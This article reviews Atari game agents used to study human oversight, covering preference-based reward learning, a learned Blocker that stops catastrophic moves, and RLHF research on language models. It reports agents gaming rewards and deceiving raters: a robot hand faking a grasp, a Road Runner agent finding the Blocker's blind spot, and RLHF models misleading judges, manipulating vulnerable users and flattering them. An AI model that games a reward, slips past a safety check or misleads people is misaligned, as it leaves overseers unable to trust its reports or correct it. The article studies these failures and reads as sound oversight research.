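# Atari-style game agents as testbeds for human oversight, and what they show about real deployments

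## Why video games are used to study how people oversee learned agents

A learned agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action, and that learned how to choose from experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its overseer is the person who judges, corrects or stops it. To study how well people oversee agents, researchers often use home video games from the late 1970s and early 1980s, above all Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. A newcomer can learn one of these games in minutes, and losing a life does no real harm.

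Most of the agents are small. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks with four image-processing layers, a memory layer of 256 units and an output layer. Each network was trained on a single game and could do nothing else. What people notice or miss in such a network does not by itself show what they would notice in the general-purpose models of 2026.

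### How the agents learn

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error using a score. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move). The game returns a new picture and a reward, a number that the agent is trained to maximise over time. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent has only the rewards to learn which moves were right, and a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the move that led to it.

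Many agents cope with this delay by learning a Q-value for every action they could take. The Q-value is a prediction of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the value Greydanus and colleagues used, a point earned a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much. Suppose an agent at a fork in a maze predicts a total discounted reward of 12 for going left and 9 for going right. It goes left, and the gap of 3 roughly measures how much the choice matters. Some methods pick clips to show an overseer from moments where that gap is large.

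The predictions start out worthless and improve with play. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, gives the standard rule, known as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to its best discounted prediction from the new situation s′. It then moves the old prediction a fraction α of the way towards that sum. Atari screens can show far too many pictures for a table of Q-values, so a neural network, called a deep Q-network, estimates them. Other agents in the oversight experiments use A3C, which learns the policy directly, along with a single estimate of how promising the present situation is. Both methods encode the policy in a large number of numerical weights, and a person can't tell from reading them what the agent will do or why.

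### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of the Atari experiments run on the same software. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that imitates the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, and presents its games to an agent through one common interface. The agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. It can send 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward at each step is usually the change in the score since the previous frame. An episode begins at a reset and ends when the game does. Researchers commonly give the agent several recent frames at once, so that it can tell which way a ball is moving, and let it choose a new action only every fourth or fifth frame.

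Bellemare and colleagues built the environment to measure general competence, not oversight. They wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party so that no experimenter could bias the test.

The score is a convenient reward, but an overseer who looks only at the score can end up approving an agent that isn't playing the game as intended. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing did best, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) adds that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what a human player would call the point of the game.

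Machado and colleagues also addressed a second reason scores can be misleading. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same moves from the same start always produce the same result, and an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves without using the screen. They showed this with a deliberately crude algorithm, the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally departing from it at random. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for a deep Q-network.

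The remedy was "sticky actions", which give the environment a 25% chance at every step of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. If the agent keeps making the same new choice, the old action persists for two steps or more only one time in sixteen. An agent that responds to the screen therefore loses little, while a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. Under sticky actions, the Brute's average score in Space Invaders dropped to 148, while the deep Q-network's stayed about the same, at 687.

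Algorithms can also develop this weakness without being designed to have it. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. They mapped which parts of the screen affected its choices and found that, as it lined up a winning shot, it depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and not on the ball. They concluded that it had overfitted to one predictable opponent. Not all current experiments use the remedy, sticky actions. *Environments*, the manual from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software, recommends a version of each game with sticky actions set to 25%. It describes another available version, which has sticky actions switched off, as the most popular.

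Atari games are largely obsolete as a test of playing skill. In 2015 the deep Q-network became the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of them. In *Agent57* (2020), Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues presented the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual set, though they note that the benchmark may understate what people can do. Later work reduced the training needed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the MEME agent averaged about 862,000 points on Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had averaged about 763,000 after 90 billion. On Alien, MEME was still far behind at that stage, with 41,000 points against Agent57's 253,000. Oversight researchers do not need players this strong. Greydanus and colleagues trained each agent for 40 million frames, which was enough to exceed the human benchmark on the three games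 they studied most closely.

Ms. Pacman appears often in this research. The player steers a character through a closed maze, earning points for each dot eaten and losing a life on contact with any of four ghosts. Eating one of a few large energy pills briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can eat them for extra points while they are blue. The player moves to the next maze after eating all the dots, and the game ends when no lives are left.

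### Four jobs of an overseer

"Oversight" covers several tasks, and a person may do one well and another badly. The game experiments separate four of them.

In the first form of oversight, the overseer chooses between behaviours by watching two samples of play and picking the better one. The overseer judges the play only after it has happened and never touches the controls. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using Atari games and simulated robots. They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, had a second network infer a reward from the choices, and trained the agent on that reward.

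Stopping an action is harder on the overseer, who has to act before the move takes effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame of Pong, Space Invaders or Road Runner for about four and a half hours and replace any move that was about to cause a catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as an outcome the overseer has declared unacceptable even once, so a single miss is a failure, however good the average performance.

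An overseer may also have to find a flaw before anyone relies on the agent. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two Space Invaders agents was defective. The defective agent could not see the position of its own ship. The participants' main evidence was a set of counterfactual states, which are slightly altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently. Greydanus and colleagues set a related problem with a different defect and provided saliency maps instead, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's output.

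Another job is working out an agent's goal. This differs from finding a flaw, because an agent may pursue the wrong goal flawlessly. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions. Some experiments combine jobs, as in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), where participants compared Pacman agents and identified what mattered to each agent's strategy.

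Much of the earlier research with human participants instead tested whether a person can predict the agent's next action. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compared the available tests and found that this one is easy to check and fits almost any environment. They object that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a correct guess about the next one reveals little about where the agent is heading. The objection seems right for at least three of the four jobs, since someone who can foresee each turn in the maze may still not notice that the agent is trying to lose. A good guess about the next move is of some use to someone who has to stop an action.

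### The researchers' reasons for choosing games

The studies explain fairly openly why they use games, and each reason they give can also make oversight look easier or harder than it is in practice.

People learn the games quickly. Olson and colleagues picked Space Invaders because someone unfamiliar with video games can follow it, and participants in the first of their two studies prepared only by playing for five minutes. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a task description of one or two sentences, and the contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so their overseer had to recognise danger but needed no skill at the game. Studies can therefore recruit from the general public. Towers and colleagues recruited 100 participants through a crowdsourcing site and paid them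 £5 each. The median participant finished in just over 14 minutes.

Experimenters can also run the games quickly and repeat them exactly. The Atari software produces up to 6,000 frames a second where the console produced 60, so an hour of play can take 36 seconds. Saunders and colleagues slowed the game while a person was watching and returned it to full speed afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues included commands to save and restore the state of the game, which let a researcher return to the same moment as often as needed. Towers and colleagues generated explanations of all four agents' decisions on the same 20 screens, so differences between the agents could not come from differences in the scenes. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list a version from 29 May 2026 that runs inside a web browser, which should make online studies simpler.

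A game gives researchers a known answer against which they can check an overseer's judgement. Christiano and colleagues hid the true score from the agent during training, then used it to grade the result. They could also replace the human with a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, and so measure what human judgement added or lost. Towers and colleagues used the reward each agent had trained on as the right answer, calling it an "objective ground truth". That description is slightly too strong, because an agent may learn something a little different from what its reward encouraged. The right answer can also depend on which measure the experimenter picks. *GANterfactual-RL* ranked its agents by both score and survival time. The agent that favoured blue ghosts averaged 2,036 points and survived 708 steps, while the one that avoided ghosts averaged 944 points and survived 6,490.

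In a video game, experimenters can plant a flaw in an agent and know exactly where it is. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" along the top of the screen that revealed the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents that could succeed by reading the hints. Olson and colleagues covered the part of the screen that showed the ship for one of two agents, and tuned the pair until their average scores were almost equal, so that the scores would not reveal which agent was faulty. Planting a goal is just as easy. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers can rewrite the reward in most environments, and the new goal can be one that no sensible player would have.

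Finally, mistakes in a video game hurt nobody. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers do not care if their agents "die millions of times" while mastering a game. They could therefore include a comparison that would be unthinkable with cars, in which agents learned with no overseer and caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. The drawback is that these events counted as catastrophes only because the experimenters defined them that way. In Pong, the catastrophe was letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen, which does the player no harm in the ordinary game.

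## Training Atari agents from people's choices between short clips

For many tasks, people can recognise good performance but can't write down a formula that rewards it, so Christiano and colleagues had a network infer the reward from people's choices between clips. They blacked out the score area of the screen so that the agent could not read the true score.

### How choices become a reward

The training has three parts, which run at the same time. The agent plays and adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. The program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent play and sends them to a person, who chooses between them. The reward model keeps adjusting its predictions to fit the person's latest choices, so the reward changes while the agent is learning.

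An Atari clip lasts 1.7 seconds, or 25 of the agent's steps. The person picks one clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors were told to play the game for five minutes, then select the clip "in which better things happen". They were told to count only events they could see in the clip, and to ignore how the agent had reached that point or how many lives it had left.

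The reward model turns predicted rewards into a predicted choice with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model. The same idea underlies Elo ratings in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

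Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.35 if the person picks A and 1.23 if they pick B. The larger penalty leads to a larger correction, which raises the predicted rewards for whatever appears in B and lowers them for A. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to predict a high reward for a screen on which an enemy ship explodes.

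A choice between two clips shows which one is better but not by how much. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a clip worth 10 loses to a clip worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the learned reward did not capture how many more points the game gives for rescuing a full load of divers than for shooting enemies. This was one reason the agents never learned to surface.

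To choose which pairs of clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices already made. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it and went back to random selection.

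Each Atari agent trained with human labels needed 5,500 comparisons, covering less than 1% of its play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that there was little point in reducing human time further. That conclusion holds for events that are common in ordinary play, but examples of a rare catastrophe take far more human time to collect.

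### Where people did worse or better than the score

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with 3,300 labels from the program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip played Pong and BeamRider nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained on the program's labels also came close to that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never reached it.

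Human labels mostly worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. The researchers suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours may explain the gap. They ran the human condition only once per game, so small differences mean little. The clear failure was Q\*bert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks. The agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game can be confusing to judge.

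In Enduro, a racing game, agents learned better from people's choices than from the game's score. The game awards points for overtaking, but an agent making random moves at the start of training rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

The same habit caused problems in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm on nine games, started the agents off with recordings of an expert player, and collected up to 6,800 comparisons per run. Human labels beat score-based ones only in BeamRider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Labeling mistakes explain part of this. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, which had little effect in most games but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. The rest came from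 the raters' ideas of good play. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

Rewarding visible progress seems to help when the agent can't keep earning the reward without moving toward the goal. Overtaking cars in Enduro meets this condition, but an agent in Pong can keep hitting the ball without scoring a point. The researchers could tell the two cases apart because they had the game scores.

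The method was meant for tasks that have no score. Christiano and colleagues used their own judgements to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars (about 1,300 comparisons) and a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips (900 comparisons, in under an hour). According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and gave a less elegant result. Elegance here was judged by eye, which is probably good enough for a backflip.

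### Endless rallies in Pong, and a hand that seemed to grasp

Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training, then letting the agent keep learning from the resulting reward model. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, playing extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The problem in this test was which clips were labelled. The labels themselves were accurate, because the program generated them from the true score. Early clips show an agent that plays badly, and a reward model fitted to them captures only part of the true reward. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the labels never covered.

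A human rater might well have missed the problem too, even with later clips. Any 1.7-second clip of an endless rally looks like competent defence, and a rater would probably mark two clips from the same rally as a tie. The flaw is obvious only to someone who watches for longer, or who sees the rally next to a clip of an agent winning a point.

The robot hand failed for a different reason. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters were watching the right behaviour at the right time, but they misjudged it because a single camera angle gave them little sense of depth. More labels of the same kind would have made things worse, since every approval of a false grasp raises the reward for the next one. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines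 to the scene so that raters could judge depth, but this required someone to know already that the hand was empty.

Raters are much less exposed to this second kind of error in Pong, because the ball, both paddles and the result of each point are on the screen. The standard rewards for the robot tasks include a penalty for large twisting forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues dropped it because raters could not see those forces in a video. This was reasonable in an experiment on learning from preferences, but it means that their results provide little evidence about how people judge an agent when part of what matters is out of view.

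### Agents that exploited a fixed reward

Ibarz and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when people stop giving feedback. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, but it did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

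When labelling continued during training, the researchers saw temporary drops of this kind but no lasting ones. Once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips, people mark it down, and the reward model changes. In the human-labelled runs, a new batch of labels about every six hours was enough for this.

There is fairly good evidence that people can correct a learned reward in Atari games if they keep watching the agent play. However, the exploit has to look bad in a clip. Their corrections would deal with most loopholes in a game that shows all its events on the screen, but would not have helped with the robot hand.

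### From game clips to written answers

Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). The method has since become a standard part of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In that setting it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with showing that RLHF was practical at scale.

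Language models are trained in much the same way. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, a reward model learns from these choices using the same formula, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one addition, a constraint that stops the model from moving too far from its version before this training.

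*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes learned reward models as still open to exploitation, especially when they rate material unlike their training data. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model faced such material when they froze it and trained new agents against it.

The Atari remedy of continuous human feedback has carried over less reliably. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, takes all the rewards in its RLHF stage from an existing public reward model and uses no new human labels. The developers added a penalty for long answers and monitored the reward on a separate set of requests. This monitoring can reveal some problems, but a reward model's score is not an independent check like the game score that Ibarz and colleagues had.

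Language models also differ from Atari agents in what people are asked to judge. When a task has something like a game score, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or tests for a program, developers now tend to train language models on that directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for models that reason or act as agents. Human preferences remain important for qualities like helpfulness, which nobody can score automatically, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers them hard to replace. Developers therefore rely most on human judgement where its errors are hardest to detect.

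Raters of language models also work with vaguer standards. The Atari raters had explicit instructions. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a 2022 project in which the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Letting raters interpret the standards can greatly affect the outcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings and found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

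Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice on a second page. On a fifth of the trials, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. This suggests that many choices were weakly held, though it doesn't prove that they were poor, and commercial raters do not face such swaps. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for the answers only 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The disagreement rate is not directly comparable with the 5% to 10% rate of mistakes in Atari, because two people can disagree about an answer without either being mistaken.

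Wu also trained reward models on labels that included a known share of deliberate errors. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which few developers would notice. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates increased. Ibarz and colleagues had seen a similar divergence between the reward model's scores and actual performance, but they could detect it by checking the game's score.

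Judging an answer can take much longer than the few seconds that Atari contractors spent comparing two clips. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes that reviewing a single conversation thoroughly can require extensive research, and that people often can't do it without help from an AI system.

### Whether training on approval misleads the raters

The robot hand suggests that training on human approval may produce behaviour that looks good to the rater whether or not it is good. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for a rater who sees only part of what happens. Such a rater compares two runs by what probably happened in each, given what was visible. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then yields the policy that looks best to the rater on average. The researchers proved that if this policy falls short of the truly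 best one, it must make its performance look better than it is, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no errors can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. If the rater tends to assume the best when no error appears, hiding errors earns approval. Their proof assumes that the system takes the rater's choices at face value. They also show that training can sometimes avoid the problem by modelling what the rater could not see, but this requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which is difficult in practice.

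In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the output of models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model answered two-choice questions about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run tests on it. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on people's verdicts about such arguments. For the programs, they used a stand-in for human checking that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests.

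After RLHF, people approved the models' output more often, but the output was hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even though the students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests.

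*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the first two rows as evidence about normal training. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, and that the reward model had not received the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

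Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They then shortened the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy was barely better than guessing, but the original pattern of predicted reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. So the missing text probably doesn't fully explain the original result.

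Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that real raters have no time to check long articles either, and that training software commonly cuts text short. The first point is partly convincing, since a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater who can't see depth. But the critics seem right to object that the original paper presented the setup as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing text.

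The human findings are harder to dismiss than the claim about normal training. People who had the passage did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. In their corrected version, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody knows whether readers would have found those errors more or less convincing. The programming result also seems more reliable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect.

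Other work supports the general worry but doesn't settle how large the effect is for paid raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). The study counted misleading statements, but those counts don't show whether readers believed them.

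Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate those users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an overseer checking a small random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong. Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that training on users' reactions creates this danger and questions only the evidence about paid raters.

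A real product has shown a milder form of the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which recorded only whether they liked an answer. Futurism, in *Flattening Flattery*, quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but positive ratings from users in trials persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. Unlike the false grasp, this flaw was visible to users, who soon complained.

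## Blocking catastrophic moves in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner

OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot after users complained, but complaints come too late for an outcome that must not happen even once. Reinforcement learning can't prevent such an outcome by itself, because an agent learns that an action is disastrous by trying it or something similar. Saunders and colleagues had a person block the agent's forbidden moves before they took effect in the game. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them.

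### A forerunner with a program as overseer

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had already described the basic mechanism. Software sits between the agent and the game and checks each proposed action. If the action is forbidden, the software blocks it and returns the same situation to the agent with a large negative reward, which makes the agent less likely to try that action again. The method needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so it can supervise any kind of agent.

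They tested it in Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong in which the agent receives a few numbers rather than a picture. Catcher has no catastrophic moves, so they counted moving the paddle faster than a speed limit as one. An agent without protection gradually learned to respect the limit, and after 400,000 actions it scored almost as well as the protected agent, but its total return over the whole run was about five times worse.

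A short program checked the paddle's speed before each move. The experiment suggests that blocking need not disrupt an agent's learning, but it provides no evidence about whether people block the right moves, because no person took part.

Abel and colleagues also worked out how much an imperfect overseer can safely forbid. If the overseer's estimate of each action's Q-value is wrong by at most β, the overseer can forbid every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one without ever forbidding the truly best action. Every action still allowed is at most 4β worse than the best. With estimates accurate to within 1 point, for example, the agent can lose at most 4 points through any one choice. The guarantee is weak when the overseer fails to recognise a disaster, because β is then very large.

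The paper's appendix outlines how a classifier could replace the program in games with too many situations to list. It also lists three problems: a person might have to watch for a very long time to supply the training examples, some disasters have causes long before they happen, and the classifier would have to stay accurate as the agent's behaviour changed. All three affected the Atari study.

### From the person to the Blocker

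In the Atari study, the agent started untrained. At each step, the person saw the screen and the action the agent proposed. Whenever the person substituted a safe action, the agent received a penalty in place of the game's reward. The software stored every screen and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had intervened.

After the person's shift, the researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker on these labels. The Blocker was an image-processing network that took the screen and the proposed action as input and scored how likely the person would have been to block that action. Its screen image was larger than the agent's and, unlike the agent's, in colour.

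The Blocker stopped any action with a score above a chosen threshold. Since a single missed catastrophe counts as a failure, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, even though this blocks many harmless moves, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

The person then left, and the agent trained under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed in place permanently, because a learning agent may try a forbidden move at any time.

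The researchers wrote a simple rule for each game to replace blocked moves, rather than having the Blocker learn which safe move to substitute. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it picked a move the Blocker accepted.

### Catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment

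Saunders and colleagues made up a rule for each game. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle out of a strip at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers it shelters behind. In Road Runner, a chase game based on the cartoon, it must not lose a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote touches the Road Runner.

"Trial without Error" calls all three catastrophes "locally avoidable", meaning that a change of course just beforehand is enough to prevent them. A paddle about to enter the forbidden strip can still move up. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the danger is obvious, no move will save the point. To prevent lost points, an overseer would have to be good at Pong and at predicting what the agent was about to do.

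The overseers were Saunders and Sastry themselves. They had helped to define the catastrophes and could slow the game down, so their job was close to the easiest kind of oversight. It was a sensible place to start, but the results give little evidence of how well an outsider would do with a vaguer instruction, or with a car that can't be slowed down while the overseer decides.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier a few times, it stayed at the far left, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. This would have left the Blocker with no examples of those barriers being shot. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for these examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.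 Changing the starting position is easy in a game but often impossible elsewhere.

### What the Blocker stopped and what it missed

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes while the person or the Blocker oversaw them, and they still learned to play well. Blocking did not appear to slow their learning.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training. The researchers tested it on agents with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the strip. This is good evidence that it had learned the rule rather than the habits of one agent, although the rule concerned only a paddle's position on a plain background.

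Road Runner was harder. Without oversight, the agent died on the first level once every 200 frames on average. The final version of the Blocker reduced this fifty-fold, to once every 10,000 frames. This still failed the study's own standard of zero catastrophes, since an agent that trained for 10 million frames at this rate would die about 1,000 times.

An earlier version of the Blocker had failed more badly. Agents in Road Runner tend to discover that they can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the first level instead of playing the second, which takes a long time to master. The early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner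 and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it.

Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker let the move through because the bird looks different in that corner from anywhere else on the screen. The agent tried many things at random, with no intention of deceiving anyone. Any death that the Blocker missed brought extra points, so training made that death more common. An agent that trains for long enough against a fixed classifier is in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained against a frozen reward model went wrong in much the same way. People can correct either a reward model or a Blocker afterwards, but the Blocker's mistake will already have allowed a catastrophe.

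The researchers checked the roughly 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of the early failure therefore seems to have come from labeling mistakes by two attentive people who knew exactly what they were looking for. The mistakes were quick to fix, but the researchers only knew to look for them because the game counts lost lives.

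### Why a penalty alone did not work

Blocking every forbidden move for ever would be unnecessary if the agent could learn its lesson and be left alone. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a second group of agents. A person blocked catastrophes at the start, as before, but afterwards nothing stopped the agents. They only received a large penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in an episode, so breaking the rule could never pay. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm limited all rewards to plus or minus one, which made such a penalty impossible and the comparison less informative.)

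These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers took a Pong agent trained under the Blocker and counted how often it still tried to enter the forbidden strip. They varied whether the agent's network was still learning, and whether the agent picked its moves at random according to the probabilities in its policy, as it normally did, or always made the most probable move.

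| How the agent picked its moves | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

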